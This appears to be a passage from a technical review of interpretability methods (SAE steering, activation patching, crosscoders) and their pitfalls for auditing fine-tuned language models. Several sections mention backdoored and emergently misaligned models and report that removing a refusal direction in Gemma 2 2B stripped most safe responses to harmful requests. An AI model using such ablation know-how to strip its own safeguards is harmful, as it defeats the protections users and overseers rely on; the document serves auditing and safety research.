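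The output score does help researchers choose features to steer with. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered features with another team's lower published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

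### Clear labels and steering performance

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with clearer labels are also better for steering, as they should be if clear labels are a good guide to effects. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model use each feature's label to predict which new passages would activate the feature. To measure steering, they had a language model rate whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They then took the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so failing on any one of them gives a low score.

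The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, this means the SAE with the clearer labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship is real but weak, and it concerns whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether any particular feature has an effect.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed how confident the model was in its likeliest next words. This selection at least doubled the average steering score in every model. They conclude that interpretability and steering are no longer linked among the most effective features, citing a correlation of −0.069. But that correlation is between a dictionary's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. A dictionary that steers well before selection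 has less room to improve, so the correlation could be near zero even if the best features in more interpretable dictionaries still steered better.

### A disclaimer feature that stopped disclaimers

Researchers often confirm a feature's label by steering the feature at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength and found that a label can fit at some strengths but not others. Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct whose top-activating passages suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. The label implies that amplifying the feature would keep this rate high.

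Instead, the rate fell to 0% when they added the feature's direction with a coefficient of 1,000, about two-thirds of the typical activation length on their test prompts. At 500, the model dropped the disclaimer and wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, where pushing it down by 200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". In both models, the label fits the feature's behaviour near its normal values but not further along the same direction.

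Some apparent switches of this kind happen because the model breaks down. Another Qwen feature seemed to show the same rise and fall, but the steered text had degenerated. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual automatic checks for loops and abnormal length did not flag some outputs whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. An auditor who relies on these checks may mistake this breakdown for an effect of the concept.

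The researchers also subtracted three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder, separately and together. Subtracting any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three with the same coefficient replaced much of the content with placeholder text. A strict detector found placeholder patterns in 7 of 72 answers. It found them in 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed in random directions that distorted the activations equally, so the size of the distortion doesn't explain the damage.

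Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the three features "jointly necessary" for these tasks, a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They subtracted a fixed vector at every token, whether or not the features were active there. Where a feature was already at zero, the subtraction may have produced an activation that never occurs naturally. Setting all three features to zero would test necessity more directly.

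### Copying natural values between runs

Che and Li avoid arbitrary strengths by taking feature values from other inputs. Each test uses a target input c₁, on which the behaviour is stronger, and a matched comparison input c₀. The feature's natural values on these inputs are Z₁ and Z₀, and Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the researcher sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is the difference in behaviour without any change to the feature:

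Δ = mean[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison run, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target run:

installation = mean[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = mean[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Rescue restores the feature to Z₁ on the target input while an edit earlier in the model, which disturbed both the feature and the behaviour, stays in place. If Y_U is the behaviour after the edit and Y_R the behaviour after restoration,

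rescue = mean[Y_R − Y_U] / mean[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

Each result is a fraction, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the copied value accounts for the whole difference. The installation result measures sufficiency. Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue results, because redundancy can mask an effect in one test but not the other.

Che and Li's test on Pythia 70M, a small language model, is an example of strong results. Earlier researchers had found features across the model's layers that help it choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". Che and Li treated 147 of these features as one set and tested it on nouns that weren't used to select them. The behaviour Y is the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's. Y averaged −3.21 after plural subjects such as "The nurses" and 4.10 after singular ones, so Δ is 7.32 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

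Installing the singular values after a plural subject raised the average score from −3.21 to 3.71, which is 0.95 of the contrast. Installing the plural values after a singular subject lowered it from 4.10 to −2.85, also 0.95. In the rescue test, editing the model's input features lowered the average score from 4.10 to 2.89, and restoring the 147 features raised it to 3.95, recovering 0.88 of the loss. Random feature sets of the same size, active about as often, moved the score by at most 0.65, but the edits to them were about half as large.

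### The unknown-entity feature

Che and Li's main experiment re-examines a well-known pair of features from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025). One tends to be active when Gemma 2 2B processes a name it can recall facts about, and the other when it processes a name it can't. Steering with the unknown-entity feature makes the model abstain, which means that instead of giving a real answer, it expresses uncertainty, declines to answer or questions whether the entity exists. This appears to show that the model uses the feature to determine when to abstain.

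Che and Li reproduced the published evidence. The known-entity and unknown-entity features separated known from unknown names with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75 on a set of 800. Che and Li then added the unknown-entity direction, at about twice the length of a typical activation, from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. This raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

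This steering raises the feature to about 118 at the end of the name, whereas its highest natural value in Che and Li's tests was 31.7. Using 400 new questions, they set the feature at that one token to a high but natural value, the 95th percentile, and then to the value that steering produces.

| Feature at the end of the name | Questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
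| Set to 15.5 (95th percentile) | 38.5% |
| Set to 117.8 (value reached by steering) | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), and the extreme value raised it by 12. Comparing the 1.5 with this 12 is fairer than comparing it with the 46-point rise under the published steering, because that experiment also edited the later tokens of the prompt and used different questions.

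The effect probably wasn't small because the edit was weak. Adding one unit of the feature's direction raised the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so Che and Li added roughly 3.5 units for every unit of increase they wanted. This moved the activation further along that direction than the SAE's decoder would for the same change in the feature.

They also ran installation and removal on 148 matched pairs of questions. The model abstained on 45 questions about known entities and 86 about unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Installing the unknown-entity feature's value reproduced 12% of this difference, and removing it eliminated 7%. For the known-entity feature, installation reproduced 5% and removal eliminated 20%.

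All four intervals include zero, but they are wide, reaching 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity feature and 0.29 for removing it. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on either feature. The results make it unlikely that one of these features carries most of the contrast at this token, but they do not show that either is idle.

A further test gives stronger evidence about the known-entity feature. Over 500 pairs of questions, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") rather than a rare alias ("BFP4F"). The feature's value was also higher for common names. Copying that value from the common-name question into the rare-name one changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6), while copying the whole residual stream vector at the same token raised it by 10.6 points. The vector at that token therefore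 contained nearly all the information behind the accuracy gain, but the feature carried almost none of it.

Setting an activation's position along a direction to a value that occurs naturally can have a large effect if the model uses that direction. As a control, Che and Li found a refusal direction by comparing prompts that told Gemma to refuse with prompts that told it to answer. At one layer and one token, they set the activation's position along this direction to its average for the refusal prompts. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 prompts.

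Setting the same direction to its average for answer prompts at that one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while deleting it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. An auditor who ran only the first test could greatly underestimate how much the model relies on the direction.

### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

The results for the two entity features might be weak because the dictionary is poor and the model represents familiarity along some other direction. Che and Li therefore took the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities and tested that direction in two models. The first four rows below show how many questions the model abstained on.

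| | Llama 3.1 8B, 400 pairs | Gemma 2 2B, 148 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, no edit | 120 | 45 |
| Known entity, value from unknown entity | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown entity, value from known entity | 287 | 61 |
| Unknown entity, no edit | 299 | 86 |
| Installation | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Removal | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Rescue | 0.26 | 0.09 |

In Llama, installing the direction produces nearly all of the difference in abstention, but removing it barely reduces that difference. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates most of the difference, but installing it reproduces only about a quarter. An auditor who only installed the direction would call it important in Llama and minor in Gemma, and one who only removed it would conclude the reverse.

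Two versions of the two-unit model reproduce these patterns. If y = max(h1, h2), either unit can produce the behaviour alone, so removing one has no effect. If y = min(h1, h2), both units must be 1, so raising only one has no effect, but lowering either one stops the behaviour. Llama looks more like the first case and Gemma more like the second.

If Llama simply held duplicate copies, restoring one after an upstream edit should bring back most of the behaviour, but the rescue was only 0.26. Che and Li suggest that later layers may have compensated for the edits, as happens in the studies of self-repair, which would have made the direction's contribution look smaller than it was.

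### How the researcher writes a value into the model

"Setting a feature to 5" can describe more than one edit. The simplest method, the decoder update, adds the required change along the feature's own direction. For a set of features with current strengths fᵢ and requested strengths fᵢ*, it computes

x′ = x + Σᵢ (fᵢ* − fᵢ) dᵢ

The encoder may not return exactly the requested strengths for the edited activation, because it measures each feature along eᵢ and the directions overlap. Che and Li's other method searches for an edit that makes the encoder return each requested strength to within 0.001.

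The method that set feature values more exactly reproduced the behaviour less well. For the 147 agreement features, installation fell from 0.95 with the decoder update to 0.80 with the exact update, and rescue fell from 0.88 to 0.56. Removal stayed high, at 0.95 with the decoder update and 0.98 with the exact one. The later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so an edit can match every requested feature value and still leave the residual stream further from its natural state.

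Natural-range tests have a milder form of the same weakness. Each copied value comes from a real input, but combining it with the rest of another input's activation may create a vector that no input would produce.

### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a combination can create a misleading result. Suppose b is the activation the researcher wants to edit, a is the activation from another run, and v is a direction of length 1. Patching along v replaces the amount of v in b with the amount in a:

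b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activation is (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h2 + h3

The network therefore returns its input, y = x, and unit h3 alone produces this output. Unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning that the output does not depend on it. Unit h2 is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but changing its value would change the output.

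Take one run with x = 1, whose activation is (1, 0, 1), and another with x = 5, whose activation is (5, 0, 5). Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units in equal parts. The amount of v is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second, so the patch adds

(4/√2) v = (2, 2, 0)

The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had copied h3.

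| Copied from the x = 5 run | Activation after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The match holds for any inputs x and x′. The patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h1 and h2, so the output becomes 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The difference between the two runs comes entirely from h1, and the patch transfers half of it to h2, where it can affect the output. No ordinary input gives h2 a value of 2. Copying h1 and h2 in full leaves the output at 1, because h2 then keeps its natural value.

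### Checks for dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John visited a shop, and John handed some milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on the order in which the names appear, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP's hidden units, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, to make the model behave as if the names had swapped places.

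An MLP multiplies its hidden units by a matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream. Any direction can therefore be written as v = v₀ + v₁, where Wv₀ = 0 and v₁ is at right angles to every such disconnected direction. This leads to three checks:

- **Patch along v₁ alone.** If v is a sound explanation, the effect should survive without the disconnected part.
- **Compare the variation along v₀ and v₁.** If the inputs differ mainly along v₀, the part that can affect the output is close to dormant.
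- **Patch the whole component.** If this has no effect while one direction inside it does, the direction may be acting through a pathway that the model leaves dormant.

The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above that it reverses. For the residual stream, "connected" means the part that the three most relevant attention heads can read.

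| Patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part alone | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction fails the checks. Most of its effect disappears when the part that provably can't reach the output is removed, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The inputs also differ much more along the disconnected part than along the connected one. The residual stream direction, by contrast, keeps nearly all its effect. MLP directions used to change facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, showed the same pattern of failure.

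GPT-2 Small's MLPs have 3,072 hidden units and write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that sit between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and a later one that reads it. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, since every update at a token passes through it. Auditors who use residual stream SAEs are therefore less exposed to this illusion, but they still need to show that the feature's natural values affect the model's behavior.

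### Cancelling pathways and the reply by Wu and colleagues

The case for calling the MLP result an illusion depends partly on how we describe the network. The direction u = (1, −1, 0)/√2 is at right angles to v. On an input x, the amounts of v and u are both x/√2. Multiplying each by its weight in the output gives a contribution of x through v and −x through u. On this description, v carries the input and u cancels it. Patching v alone stops the two contributions from cancelling, which reveals a pathway that was already active.

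Both descriptions give the same outputs, so we can't use algebra to choose between them. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their toy network, rotating the hidden units makes v look like the unit that determines the output. For real models, they think cancellation is the less likely explanation because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that such directions come from the geometry rather than from what the MLP has learned.

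Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) write in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This position is reasonable when studying what a model could do after an edit. But auditors usually want to know what produced a behaviour the model has already shown, and a pathway that was dormant at the time did not produce it. This distinction would matter less if unusual inputs could activate the same pathways, which Tanyel and Ayvaz list as an open problem.

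### Directions trained to have a large effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why trained directions so often change the output more than the whole activation does. Let Δ now stand for the difference between two runs' activations, and w for the gradient of the output score, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each coordinate. As a straight-line approximation,

effect of patching along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

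effect of copying the whole activation = w · Δ

If the researcher splits the activation into directions at right angles, the effects of those directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. The excess arises because the halfway patch also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. With w = (0, 1), copying the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is a two-dimensional version of the patching illusion.

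Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model give the other input's answer. At the last activation before the output, copying the whole vector from the other input's run reproduces that run's output exactly, so the correct effect is known. With the usual training objective, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times the correct one, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to target the correct effect, the median error was 3%.

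In six small models, copying only a direction trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one film review, copying the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the effect of switching the whole input, while copying the trained direction produced 86%. At 4,300 locations, copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even together with another part of the sentence, but DAS still changed the output. The median effect of DAS at these locations was 4% of the effect of switching the whole input. Much of the combined size of these effects depended on the trained direction changing the model's attention.

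Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside that of any trained direction. The ratio of the direction's effect to the whole activation's effect shows how much of the result is excess. If patching the whole activation has no effect, the direction's success isn't evidence that the model uses that location. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed, to see whether the effect depends on changes in attention.

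This comparison measures the size of an effect, so it can miss a misleading mechanism. In the three-unit network, patching all three hidden units gives an output of 5, the same as patching along v, so the comparison does not flag v. It exposes v only if the auditor treats h1 and h2 as a separate component. Patching a direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, even when the direction is a good explanation. In GPT-2, the effect is 140.7% for the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues defend and 123.6% for the whole activation.

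Directions that were not trained to have an effect are less prone to this inflation. Differences between class averages had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole activation, excluding one task where the comparison did not apply. Che and Li's entity directions are of this kind, so inflation probably contributed little to Llama's installation score of 0.89. SAE training does not reward effects on the output either, but an auditor who searches thousands of features for the one with the largest steering effect brings back some of the same pressure. Testing the chosen feature on new inputs helps only partly, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions usually kept their excess effect on new examples of the same kind.

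## Case studies of fine-tuned models

An auditor can often compare a fine-tuned model with the original. The features that appear only after fine-tuning are then the obvious ones to investigate. Arshavir Blackwell and John Holman found 15 such features at one layer of a model, several with very clear labels, and removed them one at a time. In 13 cases, this changed almost nothing.

Blackwell describes the experiment in *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*, an episode of an audio course. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. The training text combined archaic English translations with modern commentary, so it presented much the same philosophy in two very different styles.

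They first checked whether fine-tuning had changed the model's activations by training one SAE on the original model and another on the tuned one, then swapping them. Reconstruction error was about five times as high with the other model's SAE as with the model's own, and the gap appeared in all 779 test passages. The ratio was 6.86 for archaic passages and 4.35 for modern commentary. Blackwell takes the 4.35 as a sign that the tuned model represents the philosophy differently, and not only the style. That doesn't follow without a comparison on unrelated text. The forum post *narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that, in other narrowly tuned models, activations carry information about the training topic even on unrelated web text.

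### Feature 10347

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Blackwell and Holman trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models. About 300 of its roughly 12,000 features were active at any given layer. Fifteen features were active almost exclusively in the tuned model at layer 22 of 28.

Feature 10347 was active only in the tuned model. Its logit-lens list contained the first halves of contractions, such as "shouldn", "isn", "hasn" and "wouldn". The archaic translations use "do not" instead of "don't", so Blackwell labelled the feature a detector for avoiding contractions. The list supports this label less than it seems to, because a logit lens normally lists the tokens that a direction would make more likely, and the same list would suit a feature that promotes contractions.

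The researchers then set the feature to zero, and the model's predictions barely changed. Blackwell concludes that the feature represents contraction avoidance but does not cause it. The strongest of the 15 was feature 1168, whose list included "freedom", "holiness" and "equanimity". Both features had clear word lists, but an auditor could not have told from those lists which one mattered.

Ablating a single feature can have no visible effect if the feature has a backup, so the result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use 10347. A test based on the feature's label would be more sensitive than a general measure of predictions. It would compare the probabilities of "don't" and "do not" where either could come next, because a feature for contractions has little effect elsewhere.

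### Layer 16 and the effects of groups

At layer 16, only six features were specific to the tuned model. The audio episode reports that three of them had a causal effect, while Blackwell reports four in a later newsletter, *The Pattern Holds*. The discrepancy matters because the samples are tiny. If features at the two layers were equally likely to have an effect, a gap as large as three in six against two in 15 would arise by chance about 11% of the time. With four in six, that falls to 3%.

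Feature 9868, the strongest at layer 16, mainly affected words such as "retire", "peace" and "unconquered", which fit Marcus's theme of withdrawing into one's own mind. Groups of features had larger effects. Blackwell and Holman sorted the 211 features that both models used at this layer into five groups by which passages activated them together, and removed each group. The table shows the largest effect in any one passage for four of the groups and for feature 9868.

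| Removed at layer 16 | Number of features | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 9868 | 1 | 0.207 |
| Group for death and impermanence | 81 | 1.449 |
| Group for practical ethics and historical examples | 59 | 1.301 |
| Group for cosmology and government | 52 | 0.563 |
| Smallest group | 8 | 0.191 |

Blackwell concludes that the group is the right unit of analysis, but the table gives only limited support for this. Removing the largest group had seven times the effect of removing feature 9868, but it removed 81 times as many features. If the features' contributions are additive, they average 0.018 each. Removing 81 random features of similar strength would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the group.

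The groups are also poorly separated. Out of a maximum of 1, their silhouette score was 0.098 at layer 16 and 0.119 at layer 22.

### Evidence for reweighting

Blackwell's main conclusion is that fine-tuning worked mostly by reweighting, or making existing features stronger or weaker. At layer 22, 78% of the modern passages activated none of the 15 dedicated features, yet reconstruction error on these passages was nearly five times as high with the wrong SAE. The dedicated features explained about 35% of the variation in this ratio between passages. Blackwell attributes the other 65% to shared features, but that remainder also includes noise and any change that the dictionary failed to capture.

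Fine-tuning weakened most of the 271 shared features at layer 22, including 82% of those most active on modern text, 70% of those most active on archaic text and 64% of the rest. Blackwell therefore suggests that the archaic style emerges because fine-tuning suppresses modern features the most. The logit lens produced incoherent word fragments for the shared features, so an auditor who kept only features with readable labels would have discarded much of the likely mechanism.

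Removing the shared features cannot confirm that reweighting them produced the archaic style. If the tuned model gets worse without them, it uses them, but the original model probably did too. A researcher could instead run both models on the same text, copy the shared features' strengths from the original model into the tuned one, and see whether the archaic style fades.

### Twelve advertising styles

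Blackwell and Holman repeated the analysis on the same base model after fine-tuning it on 1,200 pieces of synthetic advertising copy. The pieces covered 12 styles, including legal boilerplate, old-money luxury and whimsical copy for children. At layer 22, 81 features were active only in the tuned model, 254 only in the original and 329 in both.

Blackwell reports that dedicated features made up 12.2% of active features in the advertising model, compared with 5.2% in the Marcus model, and infers that a more varied task recruits more of them. The two percentages seem to use different totals. The 12.2% is 81 out of 664, which includes features active only in the original model. The 5.2% is 15 out of 286, which is exactly the 15 dedicated features plus the 271 shared ones. Leaving the original-only features out of the advertising total as well raises that figure to 81 out of 410, or 20%, which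 strengthens Blackwell's point.

Removing one group of 11 new dedicated features again had almost no effect, changing the predictions by at most 0.008. Another group, with eight features, was active on all 100 children's passages and only 13 others. Blackwell calls this group a "near-dedicated circuit" for children's advertising, but its activity shows only an association. The replication concerns groups of features, so it doesn't provide a second count to compare with the 13 in 15.

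Every analysis produced at least one idle group, which Blackwell considers too consistent to be accidental. But the clustering method always returns as many groups as the researcher requests. Each analysis had five groups, some of them very small, so it isn't surprising that one has little effect.

The dictionaries are a more serious weakness. The advertising SAE had 12,000 features and only 2,400 training vectors, and the Marcus dictionary had 6.5 features for each training vector. A dictionary this large can contain entries that each fit a single training example, so some of the idle features may come from dictionary training rather than fine-tuning. The advertising study also measured reconstruction on text that the fine-tuning had not used, where the typical error ratio was 6.4 at layer 16 and 7.7 at layer 22. This makes it more likely that the activations changed, but it doesn't validate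 any particular feature.

Both experiments also use one small model and train its writing style, which affects nearly every sentence. A hidden aim might affect only a few answers and depend on a few features. The 13 in 15 result therefore shows that a clean, new feature can have almost no effect when removed, but it is a poor estimate of how often an auditor would encounter one.

### What a low-rank update can change

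Blackwell explains the idle features by the way LoRA works. A LoRA update BA of rank r, where r is a small number such as 8, can be written as

BAx = Σₖ (aₖ · x) bₖ, for k = 1 to r

Each aₖ is a row of A and each bₖ is a column of B, so the update adds a mixture of only r directions to the original matrix's output. Blackwell argues that, with so few directions available, adjusting hundreds of existing features is more efficient than building new circuits.

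A single direction can adjust many features. Suppose 100 existing features have directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and b is 0.1 times the sum of those directions. The length of b is then √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Adding 5b to the activation raises each feature by 0.5. This rank-one update strengthens all 100 features without adding a new direction to the model.

Low rank alone doesn't explain why the dedicated features would be idle. If fine-tuning added the same vector at every token, a crosscoder could represent the whole change with one dedicated feature, and removing that feature would undo the change. Low rank explains the idle features better if the change varies from token to token. The dictionary might then use a dedicated feature for a small, regular part of the change, such as a signal tied to contractions, and spread the rest over shared features. Ma and colleagues'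 model of sparsity similarly keeps a fixed cue and loses most of the variation around it.

The limit on new directions applies to each matrix separately. Rank-8 updates to two matrices in each of 28 layers provide up to 448 directions in total, so LoRA leaves room for many new features.

Some evidence suggests that LoRA does add new structure. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA's strongest directions, called intruder dimensions, were nearly at right angles to the pretrained weights, while full fine-tuning kept the weights much closer to their original structure. Intruder dimensions are still compatible with reweighting, because a direction can be a combination of many others and be nearly at right angles to each of them. In the example above, b has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each feature it strengthens.

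The weights are only indirect evidence of what LoRA does to a model's activations. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K K, 2026) describes a more direct method that isolates the adapter's contribution, BAx, and analyses it with SAEs.

### Feature drift

Reweighting has better support in models that companies have tuned for conversation. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six original models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their chat versions. They trained SAEs on 2 billion tokens using only the original models, then applied them to the chat models. If chat training had created many new concepts, these SAEs should have reconstructed the chat models' activations poorly. Unexplained variance rose by only 7–8%, and most of that increase came from switching the text from web pages to chats rather than from changing the model.

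The dictionaries still worked on the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). But the models activated quite different features on these tokens. Of the features active in at least one model, 10–50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, because the available features stay the same while the contexts that activate them change.

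A changed list of active features can exaggerate how much the model has changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on natural language inference. At layer 22, the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity between the lists of feature strengths fell to 0.557 in the largest dictionary. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length, which is enough to push many features across their activation thresholds. Chopra also found that tuning on different tasks disrupted features with labels unrelated to those tasks, so an auditor who investigates every changed feature will have to examine these as well.

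Galichin and colleagues therefore tested whether drifted features affect behaviour, using refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 features whose activity in the chat model rose most from harmless to harmful requests, and made the same selection in the original model. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to match, as closely as possible, a direction known to control refusal. The chat model's combination reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, and the original model's reached 0.34.

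Removing the first combination from the chat model lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the known refusal direction did. Removing the second combination lowered it only to about 70%. Adding the first combination made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the second made it refuse fewer than 5%.

This is strong evidence that a chat model can refuse by using directions that already existed in the model it was fine-tuned from. It is weaker evidence about the individual features. The researchers removed one combined direction, which they had fitted to a direction known to work, so the model may not use some of the 64 features.

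### Reused neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar conclusion without using a dictionary. They compared individual MLP neurons in original and fine-tuned models. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Fine-tuning doesn't change a neuron's position in the network, so a researcher can match each neuron to its counterpart without deciding whether two learned features represent the same thing.

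The fine-tuned models behaved in ways that would worry an auditor more than an archaic style would. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer leads to bad behaviour in general. A third set showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining. They also found that examining neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

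Labels for neurons can be misleading too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" to the model's answer. It does so when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label, which is based on the texts that activate it, does not include the name.

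### How a crosscoder can mark an old feature as new

If fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model already has, some features that look new may be old ones the crosscoder misclassified. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this can happen.

A crosscoder gives each feature one strength fᵢ, which it calculates from both models' activations, and two directions, one for each model:

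x̂(original) = c(original) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(original)

x̂(tuned) = c(tuned) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(tuned)

If dᵢ(original) has a length close to zero, the feature contributes nothing to the original model's reconstruction, and researchers usually classify it as specific to the tuned model. But the standard crosscoder has a sparsity penalty that also depends on these lengths:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(original)‖ + ‖dᵢ(tuned)‖)

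Minder and colleagues call one of the resulting errors complete shrinkage. Suppose fine-tuning makes a concept four times as strong, so that it contributes a vector of length 0.25 to the original model's activations and 1 to the tuned model's. If we fix the feature's strength at 1 and set λ = 0.6, training chooses the length s of the original model's direction to minimise

(0.25 − s)² + 0.6s

The minimum for s ≥ 0 is at s = 0, because even a small s increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error. The crosscoder therefore represents an old feature as a new one when fine-tuning has only strengthened it, which is the kind of change that reweighting would produce.

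The other error is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly, with a direction of length 1. One shared feature of strength 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A pair of features, one for each model, also has a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. Since the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, training may produce the pair. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which each feature was marked as specific to a different model but the two directions were identical.

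Their check, latent scaling, looks for the supposedly new feature in the original model. It finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fᵢ dᵢ(tuned) − y‖²

over many tokens. Here y is the part of the original model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. They calculate a second multiplier for the tuned model, leaving the feature's own contribution in y, and divide the first multiplier by the second. A feature that is absent from the original model should give a ratio near 0. In the example of complete shrinkage, the ratio is 0.25, above their cutoff of 0.2, so the check identifies the mistake. To detect latent decoupling, they repeat the calculation with y as each model's reconstruction and use a cutoff of 0.5.

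Minder and colleagues tested the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and doesn't penalize the directions' lengths. A duplicated pair therefore takes up two of the limited places instead of the one that a shared feature needs. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as chat-specific passed the check.

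Some of those features specific to the chat model also affected behaviour. They reduced the difference between the original and chat models' predictions, and included features for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse.

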